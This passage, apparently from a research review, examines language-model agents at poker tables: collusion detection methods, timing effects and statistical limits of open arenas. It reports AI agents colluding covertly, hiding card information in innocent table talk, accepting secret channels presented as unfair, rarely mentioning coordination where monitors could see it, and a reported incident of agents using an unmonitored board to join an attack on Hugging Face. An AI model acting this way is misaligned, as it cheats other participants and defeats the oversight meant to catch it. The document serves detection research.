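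3. The program adds up the effects of each player's actions over the hand, and does the same for the cards.
4. It averages the totals over all hands with the same three players and calculates a score for each pair.

The table shows the paper's example for a single hand. (The printed version has +2 for C's effect on A. It must be +1, because the effects of one player's actions have to add up to zero.)

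| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Cards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

C won the hand because the cards were worth 45 to it, which outweighed the 12 it lost through A's and B's actions. Someone who looked only at the chips C won would have no reason to suspect A and B of colluding.

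The **total impact** score adds the four effects that a pair's actions have on the pair itself. For A and B it is −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = +12, compared with −10 for A and C and −14 for B and C. The **marginal impact** score measures how much better each player treats its partner than the third player. For A and B:

(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33

The other two pairs score −14 and −19.

With three players, a pair's total impact equals what its actions cost the third player. Two honest experts could therefore score highly against a beginner. Mazrooei and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging each pair's scores over many third players.

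### Colluders who lose money

The researchers knew of no suitable records from human games with confirmed colluders, so they created 14 programs for a short form of three-player limit hold'em. The programs were of seven types, each with a strong and a weak version. For the colluders, the researchers calculated strategies for a modified game in which each partner values the other's winnings at 90% of its own. The colluders had an average advantage of 5.3 bb/100 over a program that doesn't collude.

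The experiment also included "accidental colluders", which always favour the player to their left or right, whoever it is. They represent bad players who help others without meaning to. Each possible group of three programs played a million hands.

| Pair | Total impact (bb/100) | Marginal impact (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Weak colluders | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Strong and weak programs that favour the right | 3.8 | 12.0 |
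| Strong programs that favour the left and the right | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Next-highest pair | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The weak colluders lost about 1.2 bb/100 overall, so a search for suspicious winners would have missed them. The detector ranked them second of 91 pairs by total impact and third by marginal impact.

However, the detector couldn't separate the deliberate colluders from the accidental ones. Scores of 3.9 and 3.8 are indistinguishable with a margin of about ±1.5 bb/100, and an accidental pair had the highest marginal impact. The detector finds players who favour each other, whatever the reason, and Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a way to decide which pairs human investigators should examine first. An investigator could identify these accidental colluders by checking whether their favours follow a particular player or a particular seat.

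Both colluding pairs still stood out when the researchers used only 100,000 hands from each group of three. But each pair played with 12 different third players, so its score was based on at least 1.2 million hands. Experiments with language models at larger tables use far fewer hands. Singla and colleagues' Poker Arena used 1,000, which would give a margin of error of at least ±47 bb/100, more than four times the strong colluders' total impact.

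### Correlated actions and surrendered equity

In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) look for collusion by measuring the mutual information between players' actions, the same measure used above for how much an action reveals about a player's cards. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, two players share 0 bits if they choose independently and at random, and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if they follow the same random draw. Bonjour and colleagues report that the method detects varying levels of collusion in that game and also works in poker.

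Honest poker players' actions are also correlated, so to detect collusion a researcher has to compare decisions made in the same public state. If the comparison groups states that are only roughly alike, copies of one model may still appear to collude because they react the same way to details the grouping ignores.

Two players can coordinate very little without a third being able to predict it if the third player's memory is much longer than theirs. *Limits of Correlation* considers a repeated game in which two players with memories of at most *k* face a third with a memory of *m*. The average mutual information between the pair's actions, given what the third player remembers, is at most *Ck*/*m*, where *C* depends on the number of possible actions.

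Softmax runs a collusion audit at its six-player tables in OS Poker. For each pair of players, it measures how much more equity one gives up to the other than to the rest of the field. For example, if A gives up 9 bb/100 to B and about 3 bb/100 to each of the others, the excess is 6. The audit flags soft play, such as checking a very strong hand against one particular opponent, and chip dumping, such as calling that opponent's large bets with a hopeless hand. It reports these cases but never changes a score, so a false alarm doesn't lower an honest player's score, but colluders keep their places in the ranking.

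An audit of surrendered equity could miss the favours that are possible in three-player Kuhn poker, because the giver loses no equity. The marginal impact score would detect them, since they still help one opponent and hurt another. However, the comparison with the field has an advantage in OS Poker, where almost all the players run on Claude models. Habits that come from the model should affect every pair and largely cancel out.

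### Reading collusion from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for collusion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing and generating text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) did this with four open-weight models, using probes trained on 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields. In the colluding runs, some agents had private instructions to work together against the group's task, while in the control runs all agents had honest instructions.

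The researchers then applied the probes, without further training, to a blackjack game in which one player tracks the cards and hides information about them in harmless-looking table talk. A partner uses that information to decide how much to bet.

The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the blackjack game, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. A language model that read only the transcripts did much worse. Even with examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

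The probe results are impressive, but Rose and colleagues tried several ways of combining the agents' scores, and none was best for every task. An investigator who has to choose a method in advance might get worse results.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes J-PACT, a detector that needs no labelled examples of collusion. J-PACT translates each agent's activations into a weighted list of words the model is disposed to output, even if it never writes them. It then looks for concepts that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the rest of the group.

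Suppose a concept makes up 9% of A's list, 4% of B's, 1% of C's and none of D's. A and B share √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06. The average for the four pairs that match A or B with C or D is 0.0125, so the excess is 0.0475. J-PACT scores each pair by averaging this excess over concepts, model layers and conversation rounds. The run's score is the highest pair score.

Molinari and Bettineschi tested J-PACT on Rose and colleagues' scenarios, again with four open-weight models. The table gives the average AUROC.

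| Scenario | J-PACT, 1 round | J-PACT, 2 rounds | J-PACT, all rounds | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees (3 rounds) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Blackjack (7 rounds) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agents with different roles (1 round) | 0.52 | – | – | 0.73 |

More rounds help because honest agents only occasionally share a concept by coincidence, while colluders repeatedly share the same ones. When J-PACT flagged a run, it almost always divided the four agents correctly into the colluding pair and the honest pair. It could not identify which pair was colluding, because with four agents it compares both pairs with the same outsiders. A table of six would not have this problem.

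J-PACT did no better than guessing when agents had different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, because honest agents with related tasks also share concepts. Poker players all have the same role, but two honest agents with similar cards might think about the same things. A poker test should therefore include pairs of honest agents with similar cards. J-PACT also requires all the agents to run on the same model. Outsiders can't apply either method to models whose developers keep the activations private.

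In both studies, the colluding and honest agents had different instructions, so a detector may partly be responding to an instruction to deceive. In one test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluders had concepts related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their activations before they replied. So did 33 of the same 100 agents when they had honest instructions.

Rose and colleagues also tried their probes in environments where agents began colluding although, as at an ordinary poker table, nobody had told them to. The probes worked only partially in these environments. In one of them, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a reader of the transcripts would have missed almost all of it.

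### Do language models coordinate without being told to?

A search of research papers found no experiment in which language models coordinated at a poker table without being told to or offered a way to do so. The search was limited and did not cover news reports or company blogs, so it may have missed such evidence.

The closest case to collusion is in *Beyond Reasoning*, where two copies of o3 were suspected of colluding, but the habits they share explain their play better than a partnership does.

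Models can also profit together without coordinating. In a side experiment, *Interactive Benchmarks* seated six language models with a program that always went all-in and another that folded whenever it could. To profit, each model only had to wait for a good hand and call the all-in program. Over 1,000 hands, all six models made money, averaging between 402 and 700 chips per hand. The all-in program lost 3,321 chips per hand, about 99% of the models' combined winnings.

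There is good evidence that language models will collude when offered a way to do so. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) used Liar's Bar, a four-player card game in which players make claims about face-down cards and the next player may challenge them. They offered models a secret message channel with one partner or a secret strategic hint, and described both as unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted each offer at least 98% of the time.

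Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused the channel when the researchers described it as cheating. When the researchers described the same channel neutrally, as private and exclusive, Claude always accepted it and Qwen accepted it 58% of the time. Whether a model refuses to cheat may therefore depend on whether someone tells it that the action is cheating.

Four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then played the game. With the secret channel, the partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. They bluffed only slightly more often, but their bluffs were safer. About 74% of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other, and 80% shared private cards. The channel came without a plan, so the models made these arrangements themselves. But before the channel opened, they had challenged other players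 at almost every opportunity, so the experiment shows little sign of tacit cooperation.

Outside games, agents have also coordinated without being instructed to. Molinari and Bettineschi mention an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unmonitored message board during an evaluation, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that large-scale coordination can emerge when agents find a way to communicate, but it is weaker evidence about poker because those agents were not competing for one another's chips.

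### An experiment that could separate the causes

A direct test could use a three-player table where players A and B are language models and player C is a fixed poker program that can't coordinate with anyone. Four choices with two settings each would give 16 combinations.

| Choice | Settings | What a difference between the settings would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A and B are copies, or different models | Shared habits or shared reasoning play a part |
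| Names | Real model names, or new aliases in each session | Agents treat an opponent differently because of its identity |
| Messages | A private channel between A and B, or none | The agents rely on an explicit agreement |
| Payoffs | A and B share their winnings, or keep their own | The agents coordinate when their interests align |

Names are worth testing separately because they may affect whom a model trusts. When Zeng and Rudzicz offered GPT-4.1 the secret hint, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, even though the candidates were listed in random order.

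Shared payoffs show whether the models can coordinate at all. If A and B fail to coordinate even when they know they share their winnings, their failure to do so with separate payoffs may reflect a lack of skill. If they coordinate well with shared payoffs but not with separate ones, that is better evidence that they compete when they are supposed to.

An experimenter can test for tacit cooperation by swapping B's and C's aliases halfway through a session. Suppose A has been going easy on B. If A starts going easy on C, who now has B's old alias, it is following the name of a remembered partner. If A keeps favouring B under the new alias, it is probably responding to how B plays.

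C's average result shows how much A and B win together, whichever of them gets the chips. With a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands, comparing the two settings of one choice to within ±5 bb/100 takes about 307,000 hands for each setting. The total of about 615,000 hands can be used for all four comparisons, but sessions with memory would require more. AIVAT can reduce the number of hands needed because the experimenter knows C's exact probabilities.

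Winnings alone could still mislead, since two copies of a strong model might beat C by more than a mixed pair does even if they don't coordinate. The experimenter should also replay single decisions. A sees the same cards and the same bet, which comes from B in one version and from C in the other. If A folds 60% of the time to one player and 50% to the other, about 400 replays of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

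*Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) provides another test for collusion. Between hands, the experimenter could offer agent A the chance to lose 1 chip so that agent B gains 2. A selfish agent should refuse unless it shares B's winnings. By combining many such offers in each round, the method can identify every coalition among six rational agents in four rounds. A language model might accept out of generosity, so the experimenter should also make A the same offer with agent C gaining the chips.

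### False alarms

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest players if collusion is rare. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 pairs of players, ten of which collude. If the detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the honest pairs, it flags about 59 pairs, of which about 50 are honest.

Calculating how unlikely a coincidence is can make these flags look more convincing than they are. In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) studied a video game in which 20 teams fight to be the last one standing. They calculate that two random teams would have a 0.09% chance of finishing next to each other in the top ten in exactly three of five matches. Using a somewhat looser standard, they found thousands of pairs of opponents with similarly close results. Most of these pairs may not have colluded, because good teams tend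 to finish near the top.

In poker, two cautious agents will seldom meet in a large pot, which can look like an agreement not to compete. An auditor should therefore compare a suspected pair with honest pairs who play in a similar style. The auditor should also test a flagged pair on hands that were not used to flag it, because the most suspicious of many pairs will usually look less suspicious in new data. Greige and colleagues send flagged players to human reviewers and impose no automatic penalties, since they consider a wrongful ban worse than a missed cheat.

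### Can a zero-sum game measure cooperation?

Poker is unsuitable for studying cooperation that benefits everyone, because every chip one player gains is a chip another player loses. An agent that never goes easy on anyone at the table is playing properly, so this isn't evidence that it would be a bad colleague.

Poker's zero-sum structure is an advantage for studying collusion. When two players jointly earn more, the others at the table lose exactly that amount, so the researcher knows who lost and how much. Joint gains are harder to interpret in a market, where two companies' pricing agents may both earn more because they colluded or because they found a more efficient way to serve customers.

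Testing cooperation that benefits everyone requires a game other than poker. Zeng and Rudzicz also used Cleanup, in which four agents collect apples that grow only if somebody keeps a shared river clean. Every agent gains from a clean river, but each would rather leave the work to the others. When two agents received a secret channel, they kept scoring, while the other two almost stopped cleaning and scoring. Poker can reproduce the secret alliance, but it has no shared resource like the river.

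## Evidence on action timing

Poker agents may be able to choose how long they think, when they speak, and when they join a table, leave or buy more chips. Most of the evidence is about thinking time, because every environment has to limit it.

### How long agents may think

Game Arena allows 60 minutes for each poker decision, Singla and colleagues' Poker Arena allows 120 seconds, and Agent Casino allows 30 seconds. Each dev.fun table shows a timer, and a whole hand is expected to take 30 to 90 seconds. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the humans who played against DeepStack took a median of 9.6 seconds per action and the program took 2.3.

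A limit in seconds effectively limits how many tokens a language model can write, because it produces these word fragments one after another. Wen, Ye and colleagues measured 0.0473 seconds per token on DeepSeek's own service (*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, 2025). The table applies that speed to the three limits.

| Environment | Time per decision | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|
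| Game Arena | 60 minutes | 76,000 |
| Poker Arena | 120 seconds | 2,500 |
| Agent Casino | 30 seconds | 630 |

A server five times as fast would allow five times as many tokens in the same time. Of two equally skilled models, the faster one would therefore lose fewer hands by running out of time when the clock is short. Network delays and outages at the model's provider also cause agents to lose hands. If a six-seat table plays a hand every 30 to 90 seconds, an agent that disconnects for ten minutes misses about 7 to 20 hands. It loses roughly 2 to 5 big blinds (bb) in forced bets, plus any chips it had already put in the pot.

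### What a few forced folds cost

When the clock runs out on an agent that faces a bet, the agent loses whatever a call would have been worth. Ignoring later betting, and counting the opponent's bet as part of the pot, this is:

loss = equity × (pot + call) − call

Suppose an agent runs out of time in three of every 100 hands.

| Decision | Pot (bb) | Call (bb) | Equity | Loss (bb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
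| Before the flop, with a hand it would have folded | – | – | – | 0 |
| On the flop, with a draw | 9 | 3 | 40% | 1.8 |
| On the river, with a pair | 30 | 10 | 45% | 8.0 |

Three late answers per 100 hands could lose an agent a total of 9.8 bb/100, about twice what a strong professional wins. *Beyond Chance?*, a study of online poker, found that the most profitable tenth of players went on to win 20 to 25 bb/100 more than the least profitable tenth. The loss from late answers could be almost half of that difference.

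The river decision accounts for most of the loss. If models reason longest about difficult decisions in large pots, they will tend to time out where folding loses the most chips, so the number of timeouts alone is a poor measure of how much they lose. The chip count is not much better, because an evaluator would need about 40,000 hands to reduce the margin of error to 9.8 bb/100. With a full log, the evaluator can calculate the loss from the cards in each timed-out hand.

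The default action when an agent runs out of time also matters. In the example hand, Agent 4 checked on the river and Agent 6 won 89 chips with its flush, 59 already in the pot and 30 from Agent 4's call. If Agent 6 had run out of time, it would have won 30 fewer chips (15 bb) with a default check and 89 fewer (44.5 bb) with a default fold, even though there was no bet to call. dev.fun describes its default simply as a fold, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't specify whether Game Arena's more lenient rule for illegal replies also covers late ones.

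### Whether models keep track of a deadline

A deadline can also change an agent's decisions before it expires. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, January 2026) tested this with negotiations over a job offer. Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, playing a manager and a candidate, had to agree on terms such as salary and start date. Each had a private table of what every option was worth, and some agreements were better for both than others.

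Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds in total to negotiate, and the software deducted speaking time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute. In one condition, the agents learned only the total time at the start. In the other, they also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. Each condition had 300 negotiations.

The agents reached a deal in 32% of negotiations with the countdown and 4% without it. Their first offers were worth about the same in both conditions, so the countdown mainly made them more willing to accept. With a limit of five to nine messages instead of a time limit, 98% to 100% of pairs reached a deal. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so the timed pairs had enough turns to agree.

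Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the models failed to track time but had enough strategic skill. The results with message limits show that the models could negotiate, but tracking time can't be the whole problem, because two-thirds of the pairs failed even with a countdown. A reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than the countdown, although it gave no times. The researchers infer that the models also have trouble turning time pressure into concessions. The comparison with message limits is imperfect because an agent with one message left knows that it must accept now, whereas an agent with 40 seconds left has to guess whether another exchange will fit.

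The agents knew the speaking rate, so they could have estimated much of the elapsed time by counting words. The average negotiation without a countdown contained 627 words, which take 251 seconds to speak. Apparently the agents didn't count them reliably.

Results for other models varied widely. The countdown raised GPT-4.1's rate of deals from 44.7% to 72.0%, but it produced a statistically significant improvement in only five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in at most 3.7% of negotiations, too few to show much about how well it tracks time. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with its reasoning mode off but in at most 3% with it on, because it wrote about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message and ran out of time. Writing that many tokens at the speed measured for DeepSeek would take 118 seconds, barely within Poker Arena's limit.

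Poker rarely requires agents to track time in this way, because the clock usually restarts with every decision. Other deadlines often depend on the number of hands. In Poker Arena, for example, the blinds rise every five hands, which is more like the message limits that the negotiators handled well. The study applies more directly to competitions that end at a fixed time, where an agent in second place may need to take risks before the last hand.

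### Games that don't wait

Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym to test agents in games that continue while the agents think. In Freeway the agent crosses a road between moving cars, in Snake it collects food without hitting anything, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a scripted partner. The game advances one step each time the agent generates a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

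The researchers compared three agent designs. A fast agent based on DeepSeek V3 answered at every step, while a planning agent based on DeepSeek R1 could reason across several steps. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models at once and let the fast one read the planner's unfinished reasoning. Each agent played 32 times per game and setting, with scores from 0 to 1.

When the time per step fell from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the planning agent's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast agent acted in time, but its strategy was weak, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. In one game of Snake, the planner correctly recognised that the nearest food was a trap, but it was analysing an out-of-date position. The fast agent saw the current position and went into the trap. The ranking was the same when the games ran on real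 time, with one step every six minutes.

During an agent's turn at a poker table, no cards are dealt and no opponent acts, so a plan can't become outdated before the agent finishes it. The fall in the planner's score therefore probably overstates the danger of slow planning for a poker player. An agent playing at several tables is closer to the planner's situation. dev.fun's interface lists the tables waiting for an agent's move, and a long analysis at one could use up the clock at another.

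When Wen and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning at the token limit, R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3. The interrupted text rarely led to a useful action, so a poker harness with a short clock needs to obtain a provisional action early.

Models may also learn to act within time limits. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained Qwen3-4B on Snake and on Frogger, a game closely related to Freeway. A version trained without time pressure lost at least 97% of its reward when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. A version trained with a clock that gradually sped up lost only 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones. A poor result at a fast poker table may therefore reflect the model's training more than its ability to reason.

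### When to speak, join and leave

Agents in poker rooms with chat often cannot choose when to speak. Agent Casino and dev.fun both require a message with every action. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) studied an agent that decides when to speak in the party game Mafia. In Mafia, a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players, who discuss their suspicions and vote people out.

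The agent first calls Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to wait or send a message, then calls it again to write any message. The prompt encourages the agent to speak more if it has sent less than its share of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more. The software then waits one second per word to imitate typing.

In 21 games with human players, the agent sent 4.28 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.54 for a human, and won about as often. The message counts are similar partly because the prompt steers the agent towards an average rate. Eckhaus and colleagues also report that 59.6% of the humans' guesses identified the agent correctly, well above the roughly 15% expected from random guessing. The humans may have recognised the agent by its messages, which were more than twice as long as theirs.

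In Mafia, the players who talked most in a discussion were especially likely to be voted out. Poker players can't vote anyone out and may lose nothing by staying silent, so this result doesn't show how often a poker agent should speak. The two-stage design would still be useful in a poker room with optional chat, where researchers could compare the agent's cards with its decisions to speak.

None of these experiments measures when agents join, leave or rebuy, although these choices can affect results. At a six-seat table, an agent that joined just after the blinds had passed and left four hands later would avoid the forced bets. Card rooms commonly prevent this by charging newcomers a big blind. Leaving while ahead can also make an agent look better than it is. If an agent of average skill leaves whenever it is 50 big blinds ahead and otherwise plays until it has lost 100 big blinds, it finishes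 ahead in about two-thirds of its sessions but wins no chips on average.

A controlled test could let an agent choose after every hand whether to stay or move to another table. If it tended to stay while a weak opponent remained and move when that opponent left, it would be choosing its opponents.

### Whether a pause reveals the cards

Response times, like bets and messages, can reveal private information. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) found that buyers in bargaining experiments took longer to reject an offer the more they gave up by rejecting it. A seller could use the delay to estimate what the item was worth to the buyer. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* found a similar pattern on eBay, where buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones.

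The evidence from poker is more limited. In *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces* (Schlicht, Shimojo and colleagues, 2010), 14 people, mostly novices, chose whether to call or fold 300 starting hands against a fixed bet. They took 167 milliseconds longer than their own averages on hands they should have folded and 134 milliseconds less on hands they should have called. No opponent was observing their timing, so they had no reason to disguise it.

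TimeMojo's *Online Poker Timing Tell Study Results Part 1* (2014) analysed about 100,000 six-player online hands volunteered by users of its timing software. Players who made the first raise within 1.54 seconds folded less often to a re-raise, and those who took at least 9.01 seconds folded more often. TimeMojo describes the differences as about 8% and 9%, but its worked example uses smaller ones, with fold rates of 63% and 71% against a baseline of 66.7%. Even with these smaller differences, a bluff that averages zero at the baseline would lose 0.5 big blinds against the fast raisers and gain 0.6 against the slow ones. This evidence is weak because the company sells timing tools and gives no margins of error.

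A player's speed may indicate how easy a decision is more than how strong the hand is. Poker Academy's *Timing tells in poker* points out that folding a hopeless hand and raising with the best possible one are both easy. It also lists influences on timing that are unrelated to the cards, such as slow connections, other tables and buttons that players press before their turn. A program's timing can also depend on how it computes its actions. DeepStack took a median of 0.04 seconds to act before the flop because it stored and reused its calculations for situations it had already met.

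A search found no study of whether a language model's delay or token count depends on the strength of its poker hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues record token counts for each turn, so Game Arena's data may offer a starting point. A researcher could also record token counts during the own-card test of Agent 6's river decision and compare the counts across the runs where it bets 30.

Even a modest difference could help an opponent. Suppose Agent 6 bluffs at the balanced rate for this bet, 25.2%, so that a call gains nothing on average. If bluffs are twice as likely as flushes to follow a long pause, the chance of a bluff after such a pause rises to 40.3%. A call then gains 0.403 × 119 − 30 = 17.9 chips on average, or about 9 bb. Agent 4 can use this only if it can see the delay. A model called only on its own turn receives no information about the pause unless the prompt includes it.

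### Remedies and their costs

**Fixed reply delays** hide thinking time by releasing every action after the same interval. Caby's *Online Timing Tells* advises human players to wait a few seconds before every action for this reason. A few seconds is too short for a model that sometimes thinks for two minutes, so the delay has to match the longest response time allowed. With a 120-second delay, the 15 decisions in the example hand would take 30 minutes, and 1,000 such hands would take about three weeks at one table. Researchers can run separate sessions in parallel, but not successive hands in a persistent room.

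**Hiding timestamps** does not slow play. The server records when each action arrives but leaves the times out of prompts and public logs. This conceals timing when the software calls each agent only on its turn and the agent has no clock. In a live room, an agent that keeps checking the table can measure the delays itself. Hiding timestamps also prevents researchers from testing whether agents can use timing as evidence.

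Token budgets give every model the same number of tokens to think with, so slow servers and networks don't affect the results. But models divide text into tokens differently, so Wen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unfair. A thousand tokens can also take far more computing power with a large model than with a small one.

**Reporting timeouts separately** lets an evaluator keep the clock while showing how much it affected the results. The evaluator could publish the number of timeouts, the estimated loss in bb/100, and whether slow reasoning or a technical failure caused them. Deleting the affected hands would favour slow models if their timeouts came mostly in difficult spots. Asking the model to make the same decision again without a clock gives a better estimate, but it takes more compute and can't show how the opponents would have played the following hands.

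## What open online arenas show

In most of the experiments above, researchers chose the players and the conditions. In an open arena, owners decide which agents to enter, how long to play and when to quit. The results are observational, so a difference between two agents' results may have causes that nobody controlled or recorded.

### PokerBattle.ai

PokerBattle.ai (2025) was a public event with a fixed field of nine language models. Rocking Robots' *LLMs sit down at the poker table and show their limits* reports that each model had $100,000 in play money and sat at four nine-seat tables at once, where the software kept topping up its stack to $2,000. The blinds were $10 and $20, and the event lasted 3,799 hands over five days, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*.

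The profits below come from the leaderboard SweetSoftPillow reported in *AI Poker Tournament Results*. The last column converts them into big blinds (bb).

| Model | Profit | bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +$36,691 | +48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +$33,641 | +44.3 |
| Grok 4 | +$28,796 | +37.9 |
| Llama 4 | −$100,000 | −131.6 or worse |

With a standard deviation of 100 bb per 100 hands, the 95% margin of error for each win rate is ±32 bb/100. If all nine models had been equally good, the luckiest would still have won about 25 bb/100 on average, or $19,000, which is roughly half of o3's profit. The order of the top two models is even weaker evidence of skill, because if o3 and Claude were equally good, a gap at least as large as theirs would appear about 86% of the time.

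There is better evidence that the top three models were stronger than the average model in the field. Each one's profit exceeds the margin of error, and all three won chips in Game Arena. But language models may play larger pots than professionals, which would widen the margin. With a standard deviation of 150 bb, it would be ±48, and even o3's result would be barely distinguishable from zero.

The top three models won a combined $99,128, almost exactly what Llama 4 lost. Llama 4 would have lost only about $12,700 by folding every hand. The leaderboard doesn't show who won Llama 4's chips, but the ranking may largely reflect which models won the most from one very weak player before it ran out of chips.

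Livschitz, an analyst cited by Rocking Robots, considers 3,800 hands too few for firm conclusions about results but enough to identify patterns in play. That many hands is enough to estimate a model's VPIP, the share of hands in which it voluntarily puts money in the pot, to within about 1.6 percentage points. Carnegie Mellon University, which built Claudico, called the program's loss to professionals a statistical tie even after 80,000 hands.

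### dev.fun's Poker Arena

dev.fun's Poker Arena has no connection with the environment of the same name built by Singla and colleagues. It opened on 3 June 2026 with six-seat tables and a $50,000 prize pool. In dev.fun's *Hobbyist coders take on PhD labs with AI Agents squaring off* (2026), a press release, the company claims that more than 30,000 registered agents played 1.2 million hands in the first week.

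If those figures are right and the tables were full, the average agent played 240 hands, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about ±127 bb/100. If 30,000 equally good agents each played 240 hands, the luckiest would appear to win roughly 265 bb/100. So an early leaderboard from such an event can't show whether a hobbyist has built a better agent than a research laboratory.

dev.fun also describes a sample of about 41,000 decisions from 2,600 hands and 39 bot systems. That is about 16 decisions per hand, which is plausible for six players. If the systems played equally often, each appears in about 400 hands, enough to study common habits but not to rank the systems. The press release doesn't explain how dev.fun chose the sample. It also states that some agents' decisions surprised analysts, but gives no example.

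The best agents were due to play the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel "Jungleman" Cates in a final at the end of June. One web search found no result for the final and no independent analysis of the arena's data, but it could have missed them. In late July, dev.fun's *The Sandbox*, a guide for people who submit agents, still listed a match against the two professionals as a prize.

According to the press release, full datasets will be released on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In early June, the account that hosts a public archive of dev.fun hands listed only that dataset, which contains 500 hands. They come from a run in early May, before the tournament, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 reference bots. The bots included a small language model fine-tuned for poker and several programs trained on Leduc poker, so the archive provides little evidence about the agents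 that entered the open tournament.

### What open entry adds

An open arena can produce behaviour that no experimenter thought to test. Game Arena compared ten models with one prompt, whereas thousands of owners may try different prompts, tools and strategies. Large numbers of hands also reveal rare events. A habit that appears once in 10,000 hands should occur about 120 times in 1.2 million hands, but would probably not appear in Singla and colleagues' 1,000 hands.

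When play continues for days, agents can meet the same opponents again, and owners can respond by changing their agents between sessions. A researcher might notice that two agents stopped raising each other after a week, which a session of 100 hands couldn't show.

An observation like this needs a controlled test before it can support a claim about cause. dev.fun stores the programs submitted to one of its two-player modes and can rerun them, so researchers with access could test them under chosen conditions. Reruns would be less reliable for agents that call an outside language model, because the provider may have changed the model since.

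### Who or what is playing

According to the June press release, the researcher track gives every builder the same language model, so they compete on poker skill alone. But under the July guide, builders can enter a Python program, a fine-tuned model or an agent that uses any language model its owner pays for. Either the rules changed or the press release was wrong. A researcher who relied on the press release could mistake a difference between models for a difference between builders.

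An agent may also have help. According to dev.fun, entries differ in their access to solvers, among other things, and the July guide allows internet access for calls to outside models. dev.fun also explains that an owner can correct an agent during a competition, for example by telling it in chat to stop bluffing on the river. If the agent then stops bluffing, the log may look like evidence that it learned from its opponents.

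The written explanations that agents submit are weak evidence for dev.fun's claim that the arena measures whether agents reason. dev.fun rejects explanations that are too general and asks for details such as equity, pot odds and the range of hands an opponent might hold. A conventional program must meet the same requirement, so its owner may have written a template or asked a language model to explain moves it didn't choose.

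One owner may also run several agents. dev.fun disqualifies coordinated agents with the same operator from prizes and treats the entry fee as a deterrent to people who enter under many identities. But invited players may not have to pay the fee themselves, which weakens the deterrent. Agents must be linked to an account on the social network X to win prizes or appear on the leaderboard, but unlinked agents can still play. An owner could in principle have several unlinked agents lose chips to a linked one on purpose. A collusion detector might flag the pattern, but it can't establish who owns the agents.

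The problem isn't unique to dev.fun. In one match on Softmax's open ladder, the players ranked first and second had the same name except for a "-1" at the end of one. They may well have the same owner, but that isn't evidence that they colluded.

Even one name can refer to several programs. On dev.fun's two-player ladder, owners may submit up to three new versions a day, and only the latest runs. *ijcai mahjong round2*, an archive of matches from a 2026 mahjong competition, warns that a player's program in the practice rounds may differ from the one entered in the tournament.

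### Quitting, re-entry and prizes

Entrants are not a random sample of developers. dev.fun recruits through campaigns on X and offers some agents tokens from partner companies, so many entrants probably follow such promotions. Dropout may matter more than this recruitment bias.

If 1,000 equally good agents play 200 hands each and those that are behind then quit, the remaining agents will have won an average of about 56 bb/100 through luck alone. They should break even over their next 200 hands, which lowers their overall average to 28 bb/100. dev.fun tells owners that a falling win rate may be due to luck, a weak style or opponents that adapt. Selective quitting produces the same decline even if no opponent adapts. dev.fun also advises owners not to change anything for at least 200 hands, but the margin of error at that point is still about ±139 bb/100.

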